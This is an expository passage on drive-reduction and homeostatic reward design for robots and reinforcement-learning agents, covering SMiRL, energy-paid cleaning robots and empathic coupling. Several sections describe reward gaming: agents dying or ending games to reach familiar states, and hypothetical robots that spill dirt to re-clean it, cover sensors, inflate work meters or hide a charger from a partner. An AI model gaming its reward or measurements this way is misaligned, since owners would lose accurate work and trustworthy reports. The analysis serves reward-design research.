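The rule for choosing parents matters just as much. If a designer copies the cleaning robots that last longest, selection will favour robots that recharge early, whereas copying those that clean the most floor in a day will favour robots that run their batteries almost flat. Singh and colleagues also had to supply the score for comparing candidates when they searched over rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty world.

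Natural selection needs no explicit score, since organisms that survive and reproduce pass on their genes. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether an agent could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. This is difficult because an individual dies too late to learn anything from its death. According to *Learning and evolution*, an animal's senses give it a great deal of information, but only very indirect evidence of how well it is doing. Evolution may be able to turn this information into a reward signal that the animal generates for itself.

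In Ackley and Littman's simulations, each organism inherited an evaluation function that rated its current situation, and it learned during its life to act in ways that led to better ratings. Organisms with a misleading evaluation function learned the wrong things and tended to die out, so selection acted on the evaluation functions as well as on behavior.

Ackley and Littman tested the method in an artificial world that also contained organisms that did not adapt. Populations with both learning and evolution were better at surviving to the end of the simulation than populations with only one. They then ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit to see whether it was stable. It lasted a long time but eventually died out.

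This is good evidence that evaluation functions can evolve without anyone writing them, though the demise of the long-running population is a warning for engineers. Selection had kept whatever had worked in that world so far, which didn't guarantee that it would work for later generations. The method also shifts work from writing rewards to building a world, and many organisms must fail along the way. That is acceptable in a simulation, but with real robots, every organism that selection removes is a broken machine.

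Some biologists doubt that animals have setpoints. In their "settling point" theory, a body variable stays steady because opposing processes balance, as in a leaking tank. If 2 litres a minute flow in and a tenth of the contents leaks out each minute, the tank settles at 20 litres, although no part of it is set to that level. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can describe such a system with a drive function whose lowest point is the settling point. A designer who leaves out the setpoint therefore still fixes a target by choosing the inflow and leak rate.

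### Drive as surprise

Keramati and Gutkin's interpretation of drive as surprise suggests that a biologist could read a species' drive function from how often healthy animals are in each body state. In information theory, surprise is the negative logarithm of a state's probability. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the probability p(H) of finding an animal in body state H falls exponentially as its drive rises:

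p(H) = e^(−D(H)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

D(H) = −ln p(H) − ln Z

Keramati and Gutkin leave out the constant and write D = −ln p(H). This doesn't change drive-reduction reward, because the constant is the same in every state and cancels out.

Suppose the body temperatures of a species form a bell curve around 37 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Apart from a constant, the surprise at temperature T is then 2 × (T − 37)², which is a squared drive with a setpoint of 37 and a weight of 2. At 39 °C the drive is 8, and that temperature is about 3,000 times less probable than 37 °C. If the standard deviation were 1 °C, the weight would fall to 0.5. The centre of the distribution determines the setpoint, its width determines the weight, and its shape determines the curvature. A drive equal to plain distance corresponds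 to a distribution with a sharper peak and more frequent extreme values.

For the designer of a new robot, choosing the distribution is therefore the same act as choosing the drive.

Active inference, a method based on the free energy principle, makes that choice explicit. An active inference agent has a distribution over the states it expects to be in and acts to make its actual states match it, so it does not need a separate reward. A designer who tells a robot to expect its motors to be at 40 °C, with a standard deviation of 5 °C, has chosen a setpoint of 40 and a weight of 1/50. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) observe in *SMiRL* that many such methods encode the task's reward function in the preferred distribution. Engineered agents of this kind are therefore open to the objection about arbitrary parameters that Karl Friston, who originated the free energy principle, raised in his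 review of Keramati and Gutkin.

An agent that minimises drive does best to keep its motors at exactly 40 °C, whereas one that matches the whole distribution should let them vary around that temperature by a few degrees. In both cases, the designer chooses the 40 °C target.

### Preferring the familiar

Berseth and colleagues avoid a preferred distribution by letting the agent estimate one from its own past. Their method, surprise minimising reinforcement learning (SMiRL), rewards an agent for being in states like those it has already visited. Each step works as follows:

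1. The agent acts and observes its new state.
2. Its reward is the logarithm of how probable that state is under a model of the states it has seen so far in the episode.
3. It adds the new state to the model.

The policy also receives the model's parameters and the number of steps so far, so it can take into account how the model will change. Berseth (2020), in *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, explains that the agent can therefore get more reward either by going to states that are already familiar or by going to new ones that will soon become familiar. A robot in changing weather might build a shelter because, although construction is unfamiliar at first, conditions inside are more predictable afterwards.

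For a simulated walking robot, the model is a separate bell curve for each observed quantity, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The reward from one quantity x is

−ln σ − (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term is a squared drive whose setpoint μ and weight both come from the agent's history. If a robot's motors have averaged 40 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a reading of 48 °C incurs a penalty of 64/8 = 8. If the standard deviation has been 8 °C, the same reading incurs a penalty of only 64/128 = 0.5. In Fahrenheit, the distance from the setpoint and σ both grow by a factor of 1.8, so the penalty is unchanged. SMiRL thus solves the problem of units that affected many of the earlier rewards. The first term, −ln σ, rewards the agent for making its experience more regular.

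The tests used simulated environments where things go wrong on their own. In a small version of Tetris, new blocks keep arriving, and a board that fills up looks unlike anything the agent has seen. After training, the SMiRL agent cleared rows almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained on the game's penalty for losing. In two versions of the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated two-legged robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it.

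Agents that sought novelty did badly in the same worlds. They made ever more varied patterns of Tetris blocks, and the walking robot jumped off the cliff. But SMiRL sometimes needed novelty too. On a moving treadmill, it did not learn a good walking gait until Berseth and colleagues added a reward for new experiences. In a maze with pursuing enemies, it found the safe room only with a bonus for exploring.

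### A quiet world has nothing to teach

SMiRL works because the surroundings disturb the agent. In a world where nothing happens unless the agent acts, it can make its life most predictable by doing very little. Berseth and colleagues acknowledged this problem and measured which games have it. They compared the entropy of a novelty seeker and a SMiRL agent with that of an agent acting at random. Entropy is higher when an agent visits more varied states. The sum of the two differences from the random agent is strongly negative when a world is chaotic by itself and skill can calm it.

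| Game | Novelty seeker minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom (Defend the Line) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

They expected SMiRL to do well in games like the first two and poorly in most Atari games, which resemble the last two. A designer who wants skilled behaviour from SMiRL therefore has to put the agent in an environment with the right dangers. A household robot with this reward might learn to protect itself well in a busy kitchen but learn almost nothing in an empty flat.

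Rewarding an agent for familiar states does not reliably keep it alive, even in a dangerous world. When death ended an episode, the Doom agent learned to die as soon as possible, because this returned it to a familiar starting position. Berseth and colleagues had to train it with a setting that made it invulnerable. In Tetris, the agent stacked its pieces in a single tower to end the game quickly, so they made the board clear itself after a loss and let the episode continue. These changes are part of the specification cost, although they are not in the reward formula.

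The conflict would be worse in a robot that had got used to a bad condition. Suppose a robot has spent most of its life with a low battery. The table uses invented figures to compare the logarithms of the two probabilities.

| Charge | Share of past time | Chance of surviving the next hour | Familiarity reward | Survival reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80% | 90% | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| 60% | 5% | 99.9% | −3.0 | −0.001 |

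The survival reward favours charging, while the familiarity reward favours staying at 15 per cent. A SMiRL agent might still charge if it could foresee that a high charge would become normal, but that would take longer the more time it had already spent at 15 per cent.

The designer also decides what the agent observes. Berseth and colleagues write that this choice strongly influences behaviour, and suggest designing tasks by including or leaving out particular observations. A robot that does not observe its charge cannot find a flat battery surprising. They also show that a designer can give the agent a target directly by filling its memory with pictures of the desired result before it starts. The Tetris agent tried to build a checkerboard when its memory was filled with pictures of one. The designer thus specifies the setpoint by example, which can be much easier than writing a formula.

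Many robots would also need a task reward beside SMiRL, so their designers would again have to choose how to weight the two. Berseth and colleagues chose a weight that made the two rewards similar in size. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added SMiRL to a reward for managing energy use and found the best weight, about 0.12, by tuning. Training on both rewards produced a policy that kept energy use more stable than training on the task reward alone.

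### Goals that people set for themselves

People have goals that don't seem to come from evolution or habit, such as becoming a lawyer or climbing a mountain. Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?* proposes that these goals work as setpoints, and that an achievement is rewarding because it brings a person closer to a setpoint.

Juechems and Summerfield begin from what they call the reward paradox. Nothing in nature awards points as a video game does. An animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out their value for itself. Homeostatic reward lets it do this for hunger and thirst. Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea to dimensions such as financial stability, moral worth and professional status. A student who has decided to become a lawyer can ask whether studying tonight brings her closer to law school, instead of comparing every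 possible future.

Some behaviour fits this account. Juechems and Summerfield cite a study of New York taxi drivers who tended to stop work once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. A driver who simply wanted more money would work longer on those days.

In one experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. The payoff depended on the number of animals of the scarcer species, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. People's choices depended on both what was on offer and which animal they had fewer of. Activity in one region of the frontal cortex tracked the imbalance between the species, and activity in another tracked how far a choice corrected it. This supports the idea that the brain can track the distance to an abstract target. But the experimenters rewarded balance, so the study doesn't show that people set such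 targets for themselves.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent pursues a goal because it expects reward. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that this explanation becomes circular if reward is progress towards a goal. They suggest that simple needs may give rise to goals, which in turn require more complex goals, and that friends and advertising also influence people's goals. They think the process is partly arbitrary and admit that they do not know how people compute their goals.

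The first suggestion is the easiest to build into a robot. A robot that needs charge could adopt the goal of reaching a charger, and then the goal of opening a door that blocks the way. Each goal would get its value from the one it serves, so the designer would not have to specify opening the door as a goal. But the value of all these goals would still depend on the robot's need for charge and the target the designer set for it.

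## A robot that must work for its energy

If opening a door can get its value from a robot's need for charge, so can a job such as cleaning, as long as the job is the robot's only source of energy. A robot that looks after itself would then also be useful to its owner. Rodney Brooks, who designed robots at MIT to run on their own for long periods, also expected them to do a task useful to whoever wanted them to exist.

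The biologist David McFarland and his co-author Thomas Bösser addressed this problem in *Intelligent Behaviour in Animals and Robots* (1993). According to Blackwell's synopsis, the book treats animals, humans and robots as control systems with several tasks, and judges their intelligence by outcomes. Biologists commonly measure an animal's success by its offspring, so an animal that eats well but never breeds is unsuccessful by that measure. Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, uses economic success instead, and credits McFarland and Bösser with the point that people invest in a robot only for the task it does. A cleaning robot that keeps itself charged but never cleans will therefore not sell.

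### The cycle of work and fuel

A self-sufficient robot works, looks for fuel, refuels and starts again. *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (McFarland and Spier, 1997) represents this cycle as a loop on a graph of energy and money. In Wawerla's account of the paper, work earns money and uses energy, the search for fuel uses only energy, and refuelling restores energy, sometimes in exchange for money. The table shows one such loop at two energy prices, using invented figures.

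| Stage | Energy | Money if energy costs 0.2 | Money if energy costs 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| After work | 30 | 22 | 22 |
| After finding fuel | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| After refuelling | 60 | 14 | 6 |

The robot's energy returns to 60 at either price. At the lower price, it makes a profit of 4 per cycle. At the higher price, it loses 4 per cycle and can no longer afford a full charge on its third visit to the charger.

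For the loop to be stable, McFarland and Spier require that it not drift towards a lethal limit. Drifting the other way, towards more money, is harmless. Ieropoulos, whose long-term goal was a robot that collects its own energy, expresses the stability condition as a rule that the robot must never build up a debt in a vital resource that it cannot repay.

Wawerla criticises the cycle for leaving out the trip from the charger back to work. If that trip used 10 units, the robot in the table would start each shift with 10 units less than the last, unless it took on more energy. He also points out that the cycle describes a robot's behaviour but doesn't specify when it should switch from work to refuelling.

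McFarland and Spier had real robots choose between working and recharging by multiplying each deficit by the strength of a cue from the surroundings and acting on the larger product. Suppose a robot has an energy deficit of 20 but sees only a faint light from the charger, with a strength of 0.1. Its work deficit is 5, and a nearby job gives a cue of 0.6. The products are 2 and 3, so it works. This rule fails if the charger is out of sight, because a cue of zero makes the product zero however large the energy deficit is. The remedy was an "ambient cue" that never falls to zero. Its strength, which someone has to choose, represents how much the robot trusts that there is a charger somewhere.

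In simulations from the same year, Spier and McFarland compared the rule with four others and found that it did very well in every environment. Wawerla reads their graphs as less favorable to the rule, because one of the others did about as well and always going to the nearest resource worked remarkably well for such a simple strategy.

### Paying a cleaner in energy

Suppose a cleaning robot uses 20 units of energy an hour to stay running, and 1 more for each square metre it cleans. Its owner gives it 3 units of energy for each square metre cleaned. Energy is its only internal variable, and its reward is drive reduction.

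Each square metre leaves the robot with 2 units, so it covers its running costs by cleaning 10 square metres an hour. If it cleans only 8, it ends the hour 4 units lower, and this deficit makes further cleaning rewarding. If it cleans 12, it ends the hour 4 units higher. Once it is above its setpoint, cleaning another square metre would increase its drive, so it slows down. It settles at

area per hour = running cost / (pay − energy used per square metre)

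| Pay per square metre | Left after cleaning it | Area cleaned per hour | Energy paid per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| 11 | 10 | 2 | 22 |

Raising the energy the robot receives for cleaning from 3 to 5 halves the amount it cleans, because it works only to replace the energy it uses. An owner who intends the increase as an incentive will get the opposite result. The New York taxi drivers who went home once they had earned enough behaved similarly.

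The exchange rate therefore specifies how much work the robot does. An owner who wants 8 square metres an hour has to set it at 1 + 20/8 = 3.5 units of energy per square metre. The setpoint has much less influence. If the owner raises it by 20 units, the robot does 10 extra square metres once and then returns to its old pace.

The formula does not include the state of the floor. If 15 square metres get dirty every hour, the robot still cleans 10 and the dirt builds up. If only 6 get dirty, it gains 12 units an hour after subtracting the energy it uses to clean, but it needs 20 to stay running, so it eventually runs out of energy even though the floor is clean. A more efficient model that needs only 10 units an hour to stay running will clean half as much.

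Giving the robot less energy per square metre gets more work out of it but brings it closer to failure. If it can clean at most 15 square metres an hour, it needs at least 2.33 units per square metre to keep running. At that rate it has to work at full speed all the time and can never make up for a bad hour. Timing also matters. At 10 square metres an hour, the robot uses 30 units an hour, so a full battery of 60 units lasts two hours. If the owner waits until the end of the day to supply the energy it has earned, the battery will already be flat, even though the total would have covered the day's use.

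### Lamps that compete for power

The best-known robots of this kind worked in an arena in Brussels that Luc Steels and McFarland devised. Steels's *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents* describes small Lego robots, a charging station, and boxes with lamps inside. The lamps shared a power supply with the charger, and when they were all fully lit, the charger had too little power left for the robots. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking against its box, but the lamp slowly brightened again. Constructor University's *The Basic Ecosystem* calls dimming the lamps a kind of working task "which is paid in energy".

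The wiring, not the robots' software, determined how much power a dimmed lamp freed, and the designers chose the number of lamps and how quickly they recovered. A robot drove towards the yellow light, hit the box, backed away, and soon headed for the light again, repeating this until the lamp was too dim to attract it. Steels did not program the robots to knock a certain number of times.

In *Tin men in pinnies*, a review of McFarland and Bösser's book, Benedict St Johnston doubted that their utility theory could deal with behaviour like this. He asked how a robot could assess the consequences of behaviour whose usefulness emerges only when simple rules operate in a particular environment. It probably couldn't do so in advance, but a robot that learns can try the behaviour and measure how its energy changes.

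Steels tried this in a simulated version of the arena. *Discovering the competitors* (1996) describes a robot that has to discover that it must fight the lamps to stay viable. According to Wawerla, the robot in a version from the following year learned by trying out random links between its sensors and a few built-in behaviours. It kept a link if the midpoint between its highest and lowest energy levels rose during the trial.

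This comes close to learning a job from hunger alone, though turning towards a lamp was one of the built-in behaviours. The robot started in an easy arena, where it was likely to find the charger by accident. Andreas Birk, who also worked on the Brussels robots, objected that the method was too slow for a robot in immediate danger of running out of power, and that what the robot learned depended heavily on the length of each trial.

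### Three ways to make cleaning worthwhile

Giving the robot energy in return for work builds the task into its environment and leaves the reward function unchanged. The designer could instead let the robot charge freely and change the reward, either by adding a bonus for cleaning or by making dirt an internal variable.

With a bonus, the robot no longer stops when it has covered its costs. Suppose it cleans one square metre per step for a bonus of 9, and its energy drive is squared. With a discount factor of 0.99, drive-reduction reward in effect costs it 0.01 times its squared deficit at every step, so hunger outweighs the bonus once the deficit passes 30 units. With a discount factor of 0.999, that point is at 95 units. A robot with a setpoint of 80 will be flat before then. (If cleaning also brings in energy, the bonus can act as a shifted setpoint, as it did for the agents that overate.)

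A robot with a large bonus may still recharge, but only to earn more bonuses. The Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda described such a robot in 1962. His imaginary Fungus Eater collects uranium ore on a distant planet and lives on the fungi that grow there. It values ore in itself and fungi only because they let it collect more ore. The cleaner that works for energy instead values energy in itself and cleans only to get it.

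Wawerla warns that a robot with Toda's priorities may choose not to refuel at all. Suppose it has enough charge for 10 more steps and earns 1 point per step of work. It can work until it stops for good, or it can use those steps to reach the charger and resume work 30 steps from now. With a discount factor of 0.99, working to the end is worth 9.6 points and recharging is worth up to 74. With a factor of 0.9, working to the end is worth 6.5 points and recharging at most 0.4, so the robot works until it stops for good.

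Making dirt an internal variable stops the robot from ignoring the state of the floor. McFarland and Spier's rule already includes a work deficit, which it treats like the energy deficit. The drive can be the squared energy deficit plus the square of the dirty area in square metres. If cleaning one square metre uses one unit of energy, a robot that is 5 units short gets a reward of 23 − 11 = 12 for cleaning one square metre when 12 are dirty. When only 4 are dirty, the reward is 7 − 11 = −4, and the robot does better to recharge first.

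The designer now has to decide how much dirt is as bad as a given energy deficit. Recording the area in square feet would multiply the dirt term by about 116. Like Maggie's boredom, the dirt term also treats a task as a need, since the robot would keep running on a filthy floor.

An owner can also make a robot's survival depend on its work. Wawerla describes a simulated Fungus Eater by the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer that faced "unemployment" if it collected ore more slowly than a threshold set by its owner. A robot whose only goal is to stay employed has no reason to do much more than the minimum.

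The closest built example of a regulated task is a set of wheeled robots that carry houseplants. Cinnamon (2004), in *Robotany*, programmed each robot with the needs of its plant, such as full sun or partial shade. If the plant had too little light, the robot searched for a brighter place, and it searched more aggressively the further the plant was from its target. This is also a simple case of giving a robot another organism's needs. In tests, the robots found light and avoided obstacles, following fixed rules rather than learning. Cinnamon left the robots' self-preservation for future work, so the tests do not show how a robot would divide its time between its plant's needs and its own.

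### Spilling dirt in order to clean it

A cleaning robot can usually make a mess as well as remove one. Suppose 4 square metres of floor are dirty, and the robot empties its bin over a fifth square metre and then cleans it up. The table gives the reward for spilling and for cleaning up, leaving out discounting and the energy used for spilling. The first two rows also leave out the energy used for cleaning.

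| How the designer couples work to reward | Spilling | Cleaning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt is an internal variable, with squared drive | −9 | +9 | 0 |
| Bonus of 3 per square metre cleaned | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Pay of 3 energy units, robot 5 units short | 0 | +16 | +16 |
| Pay of 3 energy units, robot at its setpoint | 0 | −4 | −4 |

When dirt is an internal variable, the robot gains nothing from the round trip, and it loses slightly once discounting and energy use are counted. A robot with a bonus gains 3 points every time, so it has no reason to stop.

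The robot that works for energy falls between these cases. It gains from making a mess when it is short of energy and loses from it when it has enough. In the house where only 6 square metres get dirty each hour, it could avoid running out of energy by dirtying another 4 itself. It would then clean its usual 10 square metres an hour, and an owner who checked only the totals would not notice the extra mess.

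The obvious remedy, giving the robot energy for reductions in dirt and taking away the same amount for increases, doesn't work well when other members of the household make dirt too. If they dirty 10 square metres an hour and the robot cleans 10, its gains and losses cancel out, so it does the whole job and still loses 30 units of energy an hour. The owner would have to take away energy only for the robot's own spills, which requires some way of telling who made each mess. Drive-reduction reward does not have this problem, because a robot can't run out of reward. A total of zero is still better than the negative total it would get by letting the dirt build up.

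The two approaches also give the robot opposite interests in what other people do. A robot that regulates dirt benefits from keeping children in muddy shoes out of the kitchen, while one that earns a fee for each square metre it cleans benefits from letting them in.

### Energy without work

An owner who gives a robot energy for cleaning has to control its other sources of energy. If the robot also gets 8 units an hour from a solar panel by the window, it needs only 12 more from cleaning, so it cleans 6 square metres an hour instead of 10. If it finds a wall socket it can charge from, it has no reason to clean.

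A robot can also get energy without working if another robot does the work. Steels foresaw that one robot might stay on the charger while another dimmed the lamps and eventually ran out of power. He therefore designed the arena so that one robot could not survive alone, which gave each an interest in letting the other charge. But he also reports that the finished system worked with one robot as well as with two, so the pressure to cooperate may have been weaker than he intended. The robots could signal by sound that they needed the charger. In Steels's design, a robot could also switch off the charger's guiding light to hide it from the other. According to Constructor University, researchers can model the arena as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each does better by leaving the work to others, but all do badly if nobody works.

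A robot that regulates dirt can also cheat by changing its sensor reading instead of cleaning. If 5 square metres are dirty and it covers the sensor, the reading falls to zero and it earns 25 points. Cleaning the floor would earn the same 25 points but use 5 units of energy. The robot can collect this reward only once, but it has no reason to uncover the sensor afterwards, since it would lose 1,600 points if 40 square metres were dirty by then. Staying in a clean room has the same effect if the sensor reads only the floor nearby. Drive-reduction reward prevents the robot from gaining points by spilling dirt and cleaning it up, but it does not keep the sensor reading accurate, just as it did not stop Metoyer's agents from resetting their needs.

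A robot that earns a bonus or energy for each square metre it cleans benefits when the meter records more work than it has done, but not when a sensor reports no dirt. If the meter counts the distance the robot travels with its brushes running, the robot can earn more by driving up and down a clean corridor. If the meter weighs the contents of its bin, the robot earns much more for sand near the door than for dust under the bed. A better meter can remove these opportunities, but designing one is the same work as correcting a task reward.

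Robots that run on what they collect don't need a meter. Kelly, Holland and colleagues (1999), including McFarland, planned robots that would hunt slugs on farmland and ferment them into gas to generate their own electricity. Such a robot cannot get energy from a slug it has not caught, and nobody has to decide how much energy to give it for each catch. But physics then determines how much energy a slug yields, which can be too little to keep the robot running. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* reports that the prototype, built in 2000, could find and catch slugs but would never have generated enough energy to run itself. Even a working version's goal would have differed slightly from the farmer's. With energy as its only need, it would have caught just enough slugs to keep going, and it would have run out of energy if it had ever caught them all.

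## Agents whose needs include another agent's state

A robot that cleans in exchange for energy helps its owner only as long as it needs the energy. A designer can instead add another agent's needs to the robot's own drive function, so that the robot's drive falls when the other agent eats. Yoshida and Man (2024) tested this idea on pairs of simulated agents in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. They extended the work a year later in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*.

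### One source of food for two agents

Their simplest environment imitates an experiment in which a mesh separated two capuchin monkeys. Only one monkey could reach the food, and it chose to share. In the simulation, an agent called the possessor has the food, and its partner can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. An agent with high energy has a 0.1 probability of dropping to low energy at each step, and then stays there until it gets food. At each step the possessor either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes the food, which makes its partner's energy high. The episode ends if either agent goes ten steps in a row with low energy.

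Yoshida and Man compared four conditions.

| Condition | Possessor observes partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in possessor's drive |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Cognitive empathy | yes | no |
| Affective empathy | no | yes |
| Full empathy | yes | yes |

In the last two conditions, the possessor's drive is

drive = own drive + w × partner's drive

The coupling strength w is 0.5, and the reward is the fall in this combined drive. The possessor learned by proximal policy optimisation, using a network with a memory of earlier steps. Training lasted 25,000 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99 and 20 runs per condition.

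Without coupling, the possessor rarely passed food and episodes stayed short, whether or not it could observe the partner's energy. With coupling, both agents usually survived for a long time, in episodes of up to 2,000 steps. Coupled possessors that couldn't observe the partner's energy passed food very often, while those that could passed it more selectively, when the partner was hungry.

Yoshida and Man explain that observation alone could not work here because eating is certain to keep the possessor's energy high, while passing the food risks letting it drop. A possessor that regulates only its own energy therefore always does best by eating, whatever it knows about the partner.

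The partner's death also ends the possessor's episode, but this gives a well-fed possessor with drive-reduction reward no selfish reason to help, because it has no more reward to gain. If it had earned a point for every step it survived, as the Ant does for staying healthy, it would have had a reason to feed the partner even without coupling. The result that observation is not enough to produce helping therefore depends on the reward formula. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, removed this possible incentive to keep the partner alive by letting the helper's episode continue after the partner died, and observation without coupling still produced no helping.

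### Fetching, carrying and passing

Two more environments made helping harder. In the first, the possessor moves along a row of five cells, with food at the right end and the partner stuck at the left. Energy is now continuous, with the same setpoint (0), fatal limits (−1 and 1) and drive-reduction formula as the two-nutrient animal's nutrients. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each portion of food, and the episode ends if either agent dies. Training took a million steps.

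In the second environment, which took 20 million steps, both agents roam a two-dimensional field. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move and depends on its partner for food. Accidents can also immobilise either agent at any time. Coupled agents learned to fetch food for an immobile partner, but uncoupled agents did not learn to help in either environment.

With the coupling, the designer didn't have to reward the agents for picking up food, carrying it or handing it over. Giving a point for each pass would also have encouraged the possessor to feed a partner that was already full, whereas here overfeeding raises the shared drive.

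Still, the claim that helping needed no reward of its own is only partly right. When w is 0.5, the coupled reward equals the fall in the possessor's drive plus half the fall in the partner's drive. The second part is a reward for improving the partner's condition, and Yoshida and Man describe it as a hypothetical term added to the individual's reward function.

Sanyal argues that coupling is more than a relabelled social reward, because in his controller the partner's distress first enters the helper's own internal state. But one of the four quantities the controller scores is the two agents' combined distress, weighted at −0.4, so the partner's distress lowers the score directly. Sanyal also showed that helping stops when he cuts the coupling, but removing an ordinary social reward would stop it too.

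### Too weak and too strong

Yoshida and Man set w to 0.5 in every experiment and did not let the agents learn it. The food-sharing environment is simple enough to calculate what other values would do.

Low energy adds about 2.9 to an agent's drive. Suppose the helper is fed and the partner is hungry. If the helper eats, the partner stays hungry, which adds 2.9 × w to the combined drive. If it passes the food, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry itself, which adds 0.29 on average. Passing is better if w is above 0.1. The same calculation for the other cases gives the following choices for a helper that can observe its partner and looks one step ahead.

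| Coupling strength w | Only partner hungry | Both hungry | Only helper hungry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | eats | eats | eats |
| 0.1 to 1 | passes | eats | eats |
| 1 to 10 | passes | passes | eats |
| Above 10 | passes | passes | passes |

The partner starves in the first row, and in the last the helper starves itself to guard a well-fed partner against a small risk of hunger. A helper that plans ahead with a discount factor of 0.99 starts helping at a strength of about 0.01 and stops eating only above about 90. Its best policy is the same for every strength between 0.01 and 1, so 0.5 was a safe choice in this environment.

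In other environments, the choice of strength matters more. Sanyal varied the strength in a small hand-written controller that plans but does not learn. In a single choice between eating and passing, a helper at an energy level of 0.55, whose partner was at 0.20, passed the food only if the strength was above about 0.91. At a strength of 0.95, the helper passed the food and ended at 0.54, with the partner at 0.44. If it had eaten the food, the helper would have ended at 0.79 and the partner at 0.19.

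In a longer task, the helper had to carry food along a corridor with a hazard in the middle. When the agents used little energy, the helper helped at a coupling strength of 0.25, the lowest above zero that Sanyal tested. When they used more energy, it never helped, even at a strength of 1. The helper's own energy loss rose sharply at the strongest coupling.

The right coupling strength also depends on how the partner behaves. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) studied two agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gave the other's payoff a weight of λ and its own 1 − λ. When both agents had the same λ, they cooperated in half the rounds at a λ of about 0.40 and in more than 80 per cent at 0.50. Yoshida and Man's coupling of 0.5 gives the partner a third of the total weight, or a λ of 0.33,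 which would probably be too weak in this game.

When an agent with a λ of 0.6 met one with a λ of 0, the first kept cooperating although the second did not, and earned 0 points per round while the second earned 5. Predicting its partner's behaviour better would not have protected the first agent, because its λ was fixed. Yoshida and Man's two field agents shared the same network, so neither had to deal with a partner that accepted food and never gave any.

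### Is the coupling arbitrary?

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* states that homeostatic parameters are "not arbitrarily defined." This is true of the agent's own energy, at least within the rules of the simulation, because the agent dies without it. The claim is harder to defend for the coupling, because a partner's hunger does not drain the possessor's energy or slow it down, and an uncoupled possessor can keep itself fed. Two robots sharing one battery would be different, since each would lose charge when the other did.

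Yoshida and Man could reply that the helper's survival does depend on the partner, because the partner's death ends the episode for both agents. But if both agents have to survive, Yoshida's survival reward would count them equally, so the coupling strength w should be 1. A strength of 0.5 would suit a helper that had a 50% chance of dying whenever its partner died, as long as the risks were small. A helper that could live on alone would need no coupling. Viability could therefore determine the coupling strength, but the value of 0.5 did not come from it.

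Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative if the cost to the helper is less than the benefit to the relative multiplied by how closely the two are related. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave 64 agents different sets of six artificial genes. Each agent's reward included the others' payoffs, weighted by the share of genes they had in common. The agents learned to cooperate much as the rule predicts. For example, if the cost of helping is half the benefit, an agent should help those with whom it shares more than half its genes.

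This replaces an arbitrary weight with a measured one, but the researchers still assigned the genes. A robot shares no genes with its owner. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes defining relatedness by the agents' tasks and goals, but a designer still has to choose that definition.

Evolutionary selection can also set the weights. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, evolved small networks that turned other agents' rewards into extra reward for the learner. Evolutionary theory predicts that this will not produce altruism if agents meet at random and selection acts on individual success, so the researchers either matched cooperative agents with one another or selected reward networks by the group's total return. The designer no longer sets w but still has to decide whose success selection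 acts on.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) defines the largest share of its own reward that an agent can keep while every agent still prefers to cooperate. A designer who has already decided to aim for cooperation could use this measure to avoid much trial and error.

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that vulnerable agents that depend on one another for a long time will have their own reasons to keep each other alive. They hope that nobody will then have to impose concern for others. They cite Yoshida and Man's result, but it supports their argument poorly, because the field agents depended on each other and still helped only when coupled.

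The result does not refute the argument either. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead, and its chance of an accident in that time was only about 5 per cent, so it gave little weight to the prospect of needing a partner later. Christov-Moore and colleagues report no experiment of their own. A fairer test would train uncoupled agents that plan much further ahead and meet partners that remember who helped them.

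### Reading a person's needs

In the experiments described so far, the simulator gave the helper its partner's exact energy level. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* also tests helpers that must infer this level. Each agent displays an "emotional expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network computes from its energy. The helper trains a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applies the decoder to its partner's expression.

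The table gives the average episode length over 20 trials in the row of five cells. In the table's first and last rows, the possessor observes the decoded energy level. For comparison, a partner that starts at its setpoint and gets no food dies after 333 steps.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 342 | 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

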